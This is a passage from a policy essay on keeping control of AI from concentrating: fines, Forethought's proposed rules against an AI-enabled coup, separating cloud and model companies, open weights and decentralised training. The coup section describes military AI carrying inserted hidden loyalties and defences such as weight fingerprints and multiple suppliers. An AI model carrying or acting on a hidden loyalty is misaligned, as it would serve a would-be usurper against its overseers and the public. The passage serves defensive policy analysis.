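Consider a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% comes to $1.5 billion. Suppose that by skipping required safety work the developer can release its next model four months early, which brings in $10 billion in extra sales and $3 billion in extra profit. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if

G > p × F

where G is the gain from breaking it, F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay. If p is 50%, the expected cost is $750 million, a quarter of the gain. The developer would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay the full fine. To cancel the gain at a 50% chance, the fine would have to be $6 billion, or 12% of revenue.

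EU antitrust law comes closer. The maximum fine for defying an order like the one against Meta is 10% of turnover, or $5 billion in this example. The Commission can also add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). For this developer, that would be about $6.8 million a day, or $2.5 billion over a year. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of the developer's turnover.

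An order that bars the developer from selling in the EU can cost it more than a fine. If the EU provides a fifth of the developer's revenue and 30% of that is profit, the developer loses $250 million in profit for each month it can't sell there. The loss equals the maximum fine after six months and reaches $3 billion, a full year's EU profit, after twelve. It continues until the developer complies, and customers who move to a competitor may not return.

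The Commission might not be willing to impose a ban. European hospitals, banks and software companies would lose access to the model, and they might blame the EU. A ban on a leading American developer would also anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The threat is most credible when customers have a good alternative. If one developer were far ahead of the others, a penalty would matter most for preventing capture, but the EU would also find it hardest to do without that developer's model.

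Fines based on turnover also share the weakness of revenue thresholds, since a frontier developer that sells nothing would pay at most €15 million, a trivial amount beside a $1 billion training run. And a fine on the company will not deter someone who hopes to gain lasting control of a country. Stopping that person takes personal penalties, such as prison or removal from office, or a rule that makes the attempt impossible.

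### Rules against an AI-enabled coup

Some existing limits on government and military power restrain subordinates more firmly than they restrain the person at the top. American missile crews need two officers to launch, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch alone. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home, but the Insurrection Act allows a president to send in troops in some circumstances, largely on his own judgement.

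Forethought's 2025 report on coups proposes eight rules for AI, several of which are intended to correct this. The table lists each rule, the path to a coup it is meant to block, and the main things needed to enforce it.

| Proposed rule | What it would block | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to help break it | Many kinds of coup | Training and independent testing, and an answer for cases where the law is disputed |
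| No one person controls enough military AI to stage a coup | Abuse of the chain of command | Approval by several officials, built into the systems as well as the law |
| AI refuses to help anyone get round a developer's security or insert hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties in military AI | Logs of internal use that someone independent reviews |
| Armies do not rely on one AI supplier | Hidden loyalties in military AI | At least two capable suppliers that are really independent |
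| Defenders of critical systems use powerful hacking AI before its wide release | Hacking of military AI | Several people monitoring its use, so that nobody exploits the flaws instead of fixing them |
| Weapons development with AI has substantial government oversight | A secret robot army | Knowledge of what large AI projects and factories are doing |
| Many people have access to AI for strategy and general intellectual work | Many kinds of coup | Access that the developer can't withdraw from critics |
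| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Gradual erosion of democracy | Oversight by people the government does not control |

The first rule may be the hardest to apply, although it sounds the simplest. Many of a coup leader's actions may be legal. Forethought notes that inserting a hidden loyalty may not be a crime, so it proposes a separate ban on doing so. Some misuse also looks like ordinary work. Someone who asks an AI system to find weaknesses in a government network may want to repair them or exploit them, and a single conversation may not reveal which. Forethought proposes that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions, using information about each user's job.

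Some of its technical measures take little effort. A developer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from a model's weights straight after training and store copies in several safe places. If anyone alters the weights later, the fingerprint will no longer match. This check can't detect a loyalty that somebody inserted during training, so Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of development and more than one person to review all the code. A chief executive who wanted to insert a loyalty would then need accomplices in several teams. He would need fewer if AI had replaced those teams, so Forethought wants people to keep these roles even after AI could do the work.

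Buying military AI from several suppliers is easier to check, because a legislature can see who has the contracts. How much it helps depends on how the army divides the work. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. If an army buys all its robots from one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all of them are compromised. If it divides its orders equally among three, the chance that all are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third are compromised rises to 27%.

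That trade is worth making only if the loyal robots would stop the disloyal ones. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. It proposes that AI from several independent projects help design and develop military systems, which could allow one supplier's AI to detect what another's had hidden. An army that only split its orders among suppliers would get less protection.

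The suppliers must also actually be independent. Three robot makers that all build on the same developer's model could share a hidden loyalty, and the 0.1% would go back towards 10%. Somebody would have to trace which models each supplier used, including any that wrote its software.

Two of the eight rules look like rules on conduct but count as structural measures, because they would change who holds or can use AI. Buying from several suppliers gives each of them income and a reason to stay in the field. Sharing strategic AI with legislators, auditors and opposition parties limits conduct less directly but leaves more people able to resist. Both rules also depend on how concentrated the industry already is. For example, a defence ministry can't buy from a second supplier if only one company makes good enough systems.

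## Would breaking up or separating AI companies work better?

A government that wants several independent suppliers of AI can try to create them by law. A break-up divides one company into several. Structural separation bans a company from owning businesses at two linked levels of an industry, so it may force the company to sell one of them.

### How money and contracts join the levels

Google works at all four levels of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest cloud services, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine.

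OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but both have relied on cloud companies for money and computers. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships. Its staff described what they found in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also collects these publicly reported figures:

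| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returned to the investor, a pattern FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. Internal documents suggested that several of the cloud companies saw their investments and cloud deals as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that it made them separately.

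The contracts also gave cloud companies some influence over the developers and access to their technology. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Rights like these can give a second company possession of a model, but that company is one of the few that already own the computers.

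The staff kept many of the terms anonymous, relied on documents from before October 2024 and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing in November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. Together the stakes were worth between $260 billion and $290 billion. Amazon also held notes that it could exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%. Seven technology companies were buying another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering, including Nvidia and AMD, which extends Anthropic's ownership ties to chip designers.

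The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute. In November 2025, it signed a cloud deal with Microsoft, its third large supplier.

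### Why a ban may be easier to police

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud level from the models and applications above it. A cloud company would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, to anyone and for any use, and would have no AI product of its own to favour. They expect cloud companies to put more effort into improving the cloud, and customers to have a wider choice of models. If regulators found that designing chips and running clouds worked better under one owner, those two levels could stay together.

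An equal-terms duty would instead let Google keep both its cloud and its models, but a regulator would have to keep checking that rivals got the same treatment as Google's own team. The FTC report suggests how hard this would be. Some AI developers received much bigger discounts than their cloud partners advertised, but the staff could not say whether other large customers had negotiated similar ones, because cloud companies keep those deals private and the study did not cover them. A regulator could demand the figures, but it would still have to decide whether two contracts for different chips and different periods counted as equal.

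A ban on ownership avoids that comparison if the law defines ownership well. Amazon's notes are not yet shares, and a contract can give a cloud company part of a developer's revenue or a copy of its technology without giving it any shares. A ban that covered only shares would miss these arrangements, while a broader one would require the regulator to read contracts and decide which went beyond ordinary supply. Separation still looks easier to police than equal treatment, though by less than it first appears.

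### If the cloud companies had to sell their stakes

Suppose a law gave Amazon and Google three years to sell their shares in Anthropic. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $90.4 billion from its listing and the private sale together, and Amazon and Google would need to find buyers for about three times that amount. A long deadline would help, since a rushed sale would push the price down.

Selling Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic would not change who runs the company, because those shares carry no votes. The sale would not take money out of Anthropic either, since the buyers would pay Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's existing contracts for computing power would continue.

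Anthropic would run into difficulty when it needed more money. By early 2026 it had made long-term commitments of more than $417 billion for computing, according to Reuters. The $90.4 billion would cover only about a fifth of that, and the rest would have to come from customers, lenders and new shareholders. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but only to about $4.6 billion, and its operating loss was more than $8 billion.

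Outside investors might want a larger stake than a cloud company would for the same investment. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's computing. If supplying the computing costs $3 billion, the cloud company has effectively paid $3 billion for its stake. A pension fund would pay the full $4 billion, so it would need a stake a third larger to earn the same return. The cloud company has no such advantage if it could have sold the same computing to someone else at full price, as it probably could when computing power is scarce.

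Somebody would probably still build the data centres if cloud and AI companies were separated. According to FTC staff, one cloud company noted in internal documents that it risked little by building for its AI partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That reasoning would apply even if the cloud company had no stake in its partner.

A forced sale could backfire, however, if the cloud companies kept their own model teams. Suppose Google gave Gemini the best chips and this cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion. Google, which owns 13.7% of Anthropic, would bear $13.7 billion of that loss. If it had already sold its shares, it would bear none and would have more reason to favour Gemini. Selling the stakes therefore makes sense only as part of a wider separation.

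Under Narechania and Sitaraman's proposed separation, Google would have to give up either its cloud or its models and applications. If it gave up the cloud, the Gemini team would still have the income from Google's search engine and could rent computers like any other customer. If it gave up the models and applications, the new model company would need outside investors, as Anthropic does.

### Innovation after the AT&T break-up

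The break-up of AT&T is the closest thing to a test of such a separation. AT&T is the only monopolist that American courts broke up in the past century under the law against monopolisation. In the 1970s its Bell System had about a million employees and more than 80% of the markets for local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Anyone who wanted to sell phones or long-distance calls needed Bell's local lines to reach customers, and competitors complained that Bell shut them out. The Justice Department sued in 1974. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local networks, which became seven separate companies two years later.

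The government had tried conduct rules first. To settle an earlier lawsuit, Bell agreed in 1956 to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the agreement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Competitors in that industry could use Bell's inventions but still struggled to connect their own equipment to its network, which may explain the difference.

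The break-up increased innovation in telecommunications, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). They compared patents by American inventors in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active with patents in 6,144 groups in the same broader fields where it had not. The two sets followed similar trends until 1982. From then until 1990, inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicted (margin of error 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra a year.

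Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Laboratories, one of the most productive industrial laboratories in history. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without the break-up, using a weighted mixture of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose patenting had followed a similar path. Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24%. In a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field, a rise of 37%.

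Other companies more than made up for the drop, and most of the increase came from those that already held patents. They also had more customers to sell to. Bell bought 92% of its equipment from its own manufacturer in 1982, but 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years.

The government's 1911 break-up of Standard Oil had a similar result, with a 15% rise in oil-related patents. But patents are a rough measure of innovation, and two break-ups are a small sample. The AT&T settlement also included conduct rules that required the local companies to give all long-distance carriers equal access, so its result reflects the combined effect of separation and equal access.

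AI developers are also less dependent on any one supplier than Bell's competitors were. A household had one telephone line, while a developer can choose among three large clouds and several smaller ones. Separating the clouds from the models would probably make less difference than opening Bell's network did, unless computing power became much scarcer.

### Google keeps its browser

The Google search case shows that courts have become cautious about break-ups. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android operating system.

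He refused in 2025, finding that Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restrictions. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts, but it can still pay to be the default. It must also share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results. The order took effect on 3 February 2026. By late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counted as a competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

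Google wants to exclude OpenAI and similar AI companies from getting the data, arguing that their products "did not even exist" in the period the lawsuit covers. In November the technical committee told the judge that AI companies could receive search results while Google blocked their use for "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

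Google is asking the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, while the government wants it to consider a ban on payments for default status. The states that joined the lawsuit say that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google loses, it could still go to the Supreme Court (Mediafax, *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*).

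By then the case will be more than six years old, and the AT&T break-up took about nine years from lawsuit to separation. A leading AI developer stays ahead of its followers for four to seven months. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to stop a company that is pulling ahead, although they might still loosen ownership ties that last for years.

A legislature could impose separation by statute without first proving that a company had broken the law, as Congress did with the railroads in 1906. But Congress would have to act against some of the richest companies in the world, and by late 2026 it had not passed even a law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans.

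### What separation might cost

Companies that work at several levels can design the parts to fit together. Amazon and Anthropic develop AI chips jointly, and Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Because these partners were separate companies, the examples also suggest that contracts can achieve much of the benefit. Google has a better case for staying whole because it designs chips and trains models itself. Its chips also give Nvidia some competition. Goldstein and Salib leave the effects of such integration out of their main analysis and say the resulting market power is hard to predict.

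Another objection, from Goldstein and Salib, is that market power pays for research. Their main target, though, is utility-style regulation, which lets one company dominate but controls its prices and quality. They reject it because even experts disagree about how AI will progress, and they think the best way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. This reasoning hardly counts against separation, which would leave more companies free to make those bets if they could raise the money. Goldstein and Salib also say that measures to increase competition fit their analysis, though they doubt that public funding for new developers would achieve much.

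Bell's experience also weakens the objection. Its monopoly had paid for a great laboratory, but a monopolist has little reason to replace products it already sells. Bell Laboratories invented an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T kept it secret because it feared people would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded.

Critics also worry that smaller companies would fall behind foreign ones. Officials raised national security objections to the AT&T case too, and William Baxter of the Justice Department had to resist Defense Department pressure to settle it. But the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute than the American leaders, so a company doesn't need to own a huge cloud to come close. Narechania and Sitaraman add that concentration is itself a security risk, because a country that relies on one supplier is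 vulnerable if that supplier fails.

If a government splits up the developer itself, the danger of falling behind is greater. Both successors could keep a complete copy of the model, but they would have to divide the computers and the staff. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a leading developer's effective compute grows fourteenfold each year. At that rate, losing half of it would set each successor back by about three months, and they would lose more time rebuilding their research teams. The best open models trail by about four months on average, so a badly managed split could erase the American lead.

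### Who would still be in charge

Separation would work best against market capture. It would stop a cloud company from using its computers to favour its own models, and new developers would no longer have to rent computers from a competitor. It might also reduce regulatory capture a little, because cloud companies and developers would have different interests and might lobby against each other. They could still unite against rules that burdened them all.

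A ban on owning both clouds and models would affect the capture of AI capability indirectly. If more developers could get computing power on fair terms, a leader would find it harder to build a lasting advantage. But the ban would not by itself add any frontier developers. Seven companies had models close to the frontier in May 2026. If governments split each of them in two, fourteen chief executives would still decide who could use the best systems. Fourteen would find it harder to act together than seven, though, and a government that wanted to control them all would have more companies to take over.

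Selling shares to more people also does not give those people control of the company. Anthropic has thousands of potential shareholders, and its owners include Amazon and Google, two of the world's largest companies, yet its founders keep control. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the company has five classes of shares, three of which carry control but no right to profits. People who buy the ordinary shares get income and a vote, but not enough votes to take control. A separation law that forced Amazon and Google to sell their shares would give their part of the income to other investors, but it would not stop an executive from keeping the company's best model for himself.

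## Do open weights and decentralised training spread power?

A law that separates AI companies leaves each developer with the only copy of its best model. Two other structural measures would change that. A developer can publish its model's weights for anyone to copy, or people with ordinary internet connections can pool their computers to train their own model.

### What a copy of the weights lets someone do

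Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without an account and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data). A newspaper could use such a model to search leaked documents without showing them to the developer. A government could not stop the newspaper by having the developer cut off its access.

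Licences restrict some of these freedoms. Narechania and Sitaraman note that some licences forbid using an open product to challenge its owner, and cite Meta's licence for Llama 3.1. But a licence is a conduct rule, so the developer has to discover a breach and go to court to enforce it, and the user's copy of the model keeps working in the meantime.

A copy of a model's weights is of little use without a computer that can hold it. Weights stored at 16 bits take up two bytes each, so a model with 10 billion weights (also called parameters) needs 20 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which a high-end gaming graphics card has. A model with 535 billion needs 1,070 GB. Storing each weight at 4 bits reduces this to about 270 GB, with some loss of accuracy, but that still requires several specialised chips. Serving thousands of users takes many more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma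 and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing weights does not spread a capability on a large scale, because most people and organisations can't afford the compute.

Open weights still help people who can't afford the hardware. Any company with enough compute can host an open model and sell access to it, as Together AI does. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. With a closed model, the developer decides who may sell access.

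Building the next model takes data and skill that the weights don't supply. Meta and Google released Llama and Gemma without the data and code used to build them, as Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) points out. Someone with only the weights can adapt the model but can't rebuild it or search the training data for signs of a hidden loyalty.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publishes everything, including its failed experiments. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, and published the code, data recipe and results during training. The run used 11 large Nvidia systems. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history, and thanks the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation for donating the compute. Jen-Hsun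 Huang is Nvidia's chief executive. Anyone can copy Marin's methods, but few could repeat the run without a similar donation.

### The next release may never come

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a developer can stop publishing new ones. Meta was the best-known American supplier of open models until April 2026, when it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. It did not release Muse Spark's weights. People who had built on Llama still had their copies, but they had no successor to them and no say in the decision. They also had no say in August when, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

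The strongest open models now come from China. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on a public index, ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Relying on open models to limit the power of American developers therefore means relying on a few Chinese companies, and on a government that could order them to stop releasing those models. The companies might also stop by choice if they took the lead and could gain more by selling exclusive access. If every supplier stopped and the frontier kept moving, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months within a year.

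Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the site where people find open models. It confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026 and promised to leave the site open (The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since everyone who runs their own model needs chips. It has less reason to give equal prominence to models that run best on a competitor's chips.

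The purchase doesn't affect copies people already have, and developers can publish weights on other websites. The purchase matters more for newcomers, who need people to find them. If Nvidia changed its mind, the open-model community could move elsewhere, but rebuilding the collection of models and tools would take time.

### Is open competition a false promise?

Several scholars and companies, including Hugging Face, have argued that open models will promote competition. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a "false promise". They first object that "open" covers everything from a model with restricted weights to one with published data and code, so a general claim that openness brings competition is too broad. This criticism is fair, but it has less force against a specific claim, such as that a hospital with its own copy of a model can't lose it when the supplier raises prices.

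Narechania and Sitaraman argue mainly that open models still depend on the companies that dominate chips and clouds, and that those companies can favour their own models. A cloud company can also profit from other people's open work. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source MongoDB, competing with the people whose work it used. Narechania and Sitaraman add that Linux never seriously challenged Windows, and that the leading browsers adopted Firefox's innovations and left it with a small share of users.

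One argument, based on comparisons with open-source software, is that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones from companies with their own clouds and applications. That has not happened so far, as the best open models have stayed within months of the frontier. The comparisons also give different results in different markets. Linux has a small share of desktop computers, but it runs most of the world's servers, and Google built Android on it.

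Dominant companies can also use openness to their advantage. Giving away Android's code attracted developers and helped Google compete with Apple, but the phone market still has only two important operating systems. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building models, and can easily adopt what other people build with it. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and Huang's gift to Marin fit this pattern, since both support a community that buys Nvidia's chips.

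Still, outsiders can benefit from open weights whatever a company's motives for releasing them. Meta may have published Llama to weaken its competitors, but the people who downloaded it still got a copy. Narechania and Sitaraman are mostly concerned with market capture, and market share is a sensible test of that. But a small group loses its exclusive access once capable outsiders have an equally good model, even if those outsiders have 2% of the market. Narechania and Sitaraman's objection is strongest on compute, because outsiders who rent all their computers from the same three cloud providers could lose the ability to run their copies.

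### Why training needs fast connections

Supporters of decentralised training want to train models on computers owned by many people, so that users don't have to depend on a company's next release. This is difficult because the machines in a training run have to exchange so much information.

In ordinary training, each machine has a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. It processes some text, measures the model's errors and calculates how each weight should change to reduce them. The machines then send each other these calculations, average them and all make the same change before the next step. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

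In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home connections are far too slow for that. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits, each machine has to send 20 GB, or 160 billion bits. At 100 million bits a second, this takes

160,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1,600 seconds

or almost 27 minutes for a single step. A run of 100,000 steps would spend five years sending data. The true figure is roughly double, because the machines also have to pass on the averaged result.

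Waiting for every machine also means that one failed machine holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that when Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta owned the chips and could replace them, whereas volunteers may switch their computers off.

### Exchanging less often

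A method called DiLoCo makes the exchanges rare. Every machine, or group of machines in one place, starts with the same weights and trains alone for up to 500 steps. It then sends only the total change in its weights. The machines average these changes, update the shared model and start again from there. In the example above, one exchange every 500 steps takes an average of

1,600 ÷ 500 = 3.2 seconds a step

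so the run of 100,000 steps would spend less than four days sending data instead of five years.

The method is less efficient because machines that train separately update the model in slightly different directions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one in a data centre to reach the same quality.

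Developers can also send less each time. The company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, using a variant of DiLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Participants saved the remaining changes and added them to later updates. In a test with 20 participants, the machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds.

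Anyone with suitable equipment could join, so the organisers had to guard against people who sent useless updates to collect a reward. A program called a validator tested whether each update improved the model on a small sample of text. It also assigned each participant specific data to train on. If an update helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned data, it might have been copied, so the validator lowered its score.

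"Suitable equipment" meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, because each participant had to hold the whole model. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but only about 17 contributed to an average update. The group was much wider than one company but hardly included the general public.

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research avoid that requirement with Agora, a system that splits a model's layers into stages and gives each participant only one. Text passes through the stages in order, from machine to machine, and the system compresses the data sent between them about a hundredfold. In 2026 they trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63% as efficient as a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips.

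### How large the runs have become

A common estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The table uses the same formula for Consilience, an earlier model by Nous Research, and for Pluralis-8B. Its other figures are published estimates.

| Model | How developers trained it | Parameters | Compute (operations) |
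|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | Over the internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet, open participation | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Over the internet, open participation | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Marin | In one place, donated compute | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 2.7 × 10^24 |
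| Grok 4 | By one company, xAI | Not published | About 5 × 10^26 |

Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Even Marin, with its donated chips, used less than a hundredth.

Lidin and colleagues compared their model, Covenant-72B, with others on standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. Two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, scored far lower, at 32.7% and 24.2%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%.

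These are the developers' own results, and the models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2-70B came out in July 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B's results. Matching it shows that training over the internet can produce a normal model for its size, but at a level that frontier developers passed long ago.

### Could volunteers catch up?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. It estimated that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued.

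The first rate is hard to sustain, because it started from almost nothing. Epoch AI looked at comparable projects to estimate how large decentralised training might become. Folding@home, the largest project in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could at its peak have trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has some $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, a frontier run at the time of the estimate. Paying people therefore seems to attract far more compute than asking for volunteers, but somebody has to provide the money. Epoch AI thought decentralised developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

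Reinforcement learning may suit decentralised training better, because much of the work is having the model attempt problems, which separate machines can do with little communication. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect started from an existing open model, QwQ-32B, and used more than 800 machines to generate attempts. Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, although they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

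### The same methods help the largest companies

Kryś and colleagues distinguish decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computers without a central coordinator, from distributed training, in which one company links data centres in several places. Both benefit when computers need to exchange data less often. Frontier developers already link their own sites; OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre.

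Large companies decentralise training mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could train one model with 10 gigawatts of power, more than any American power plant can supply. The design connects 23 data centres near existing gas plants with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. This private network would be fast enough for the machines to exchange updates after every step, so the company would not need DiLoCo.

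Better methods for slow connections could make such networks cheaper or let them span longer distances. Google has an obvious interest in these methods, and its staff continue to develop them, for instance in Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any useful innovation quickly and keep their lead. A new method lets volunteers use computers they couldn't use before, but it may also remove a limit on the size of the leader's next training run, so we can't tell from the method alone whether the gap will shrink.

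### Who controls a blockchain AI network?

Covenant AI coordinated its training run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in its own currency, TAO. Paying participants could solve the shortage of volunteers, but it also raises the question of who decides which work to pay for.

Bittensor consists of many small markets, called subnets, each for a different task. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Miners receive 41% of new TAO, the network's token, validators receive 41%, and the subnet's creator receives 18% (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the amount of TAO it has deposited. The network finds the median score weighted by stake and reduces the influence of scores that differ too much from it. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the median.

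Suppose ten validators score a miner. Nine hold 5% of the stake each and give it 0.8, while the tenth holds 55% and gives it 0.2. The stake-weighted median is 0.2, so the miner's pay falls, and the nine who disagreed with the largest holder lose income too.

Lui and Sun examined records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. That figure includes miners, most of whom need little stake. Among validators alone, whose stake gives them votes, the top 1% held a median of 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

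Miners' rewards also correlated more strongly with their stake (mostly 0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance scores (0.1 to 0.3). Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so some of the imbalance may fade as a network grows. Lui and Sun also propose capping the stake that counts, although someone could get round a cap by splitting their TAO among several wallets.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a company in the same field, and their data stop just before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets. Even so, the basic problem follows from Bittensor's design, which lets anyone join but also lets people buy votes and gives more TAO to those who already have the most. *Between Concentration and Decentralization* (Lau, 2026), a student essay that surveys the research, describes low turnout and dominance by a few wealthy members in other organisations that vote with tokens.

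Covenant AI later left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralisation theatre" and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the public believed. The company said it had lost its subnet rewards and moderator rights. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that TAO fell by about 18%, and cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. If they are true, one person could punish the team behind the network's most celebrated model.

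### What each approach spreads

| Approach | Possession | Access | Decision rights | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
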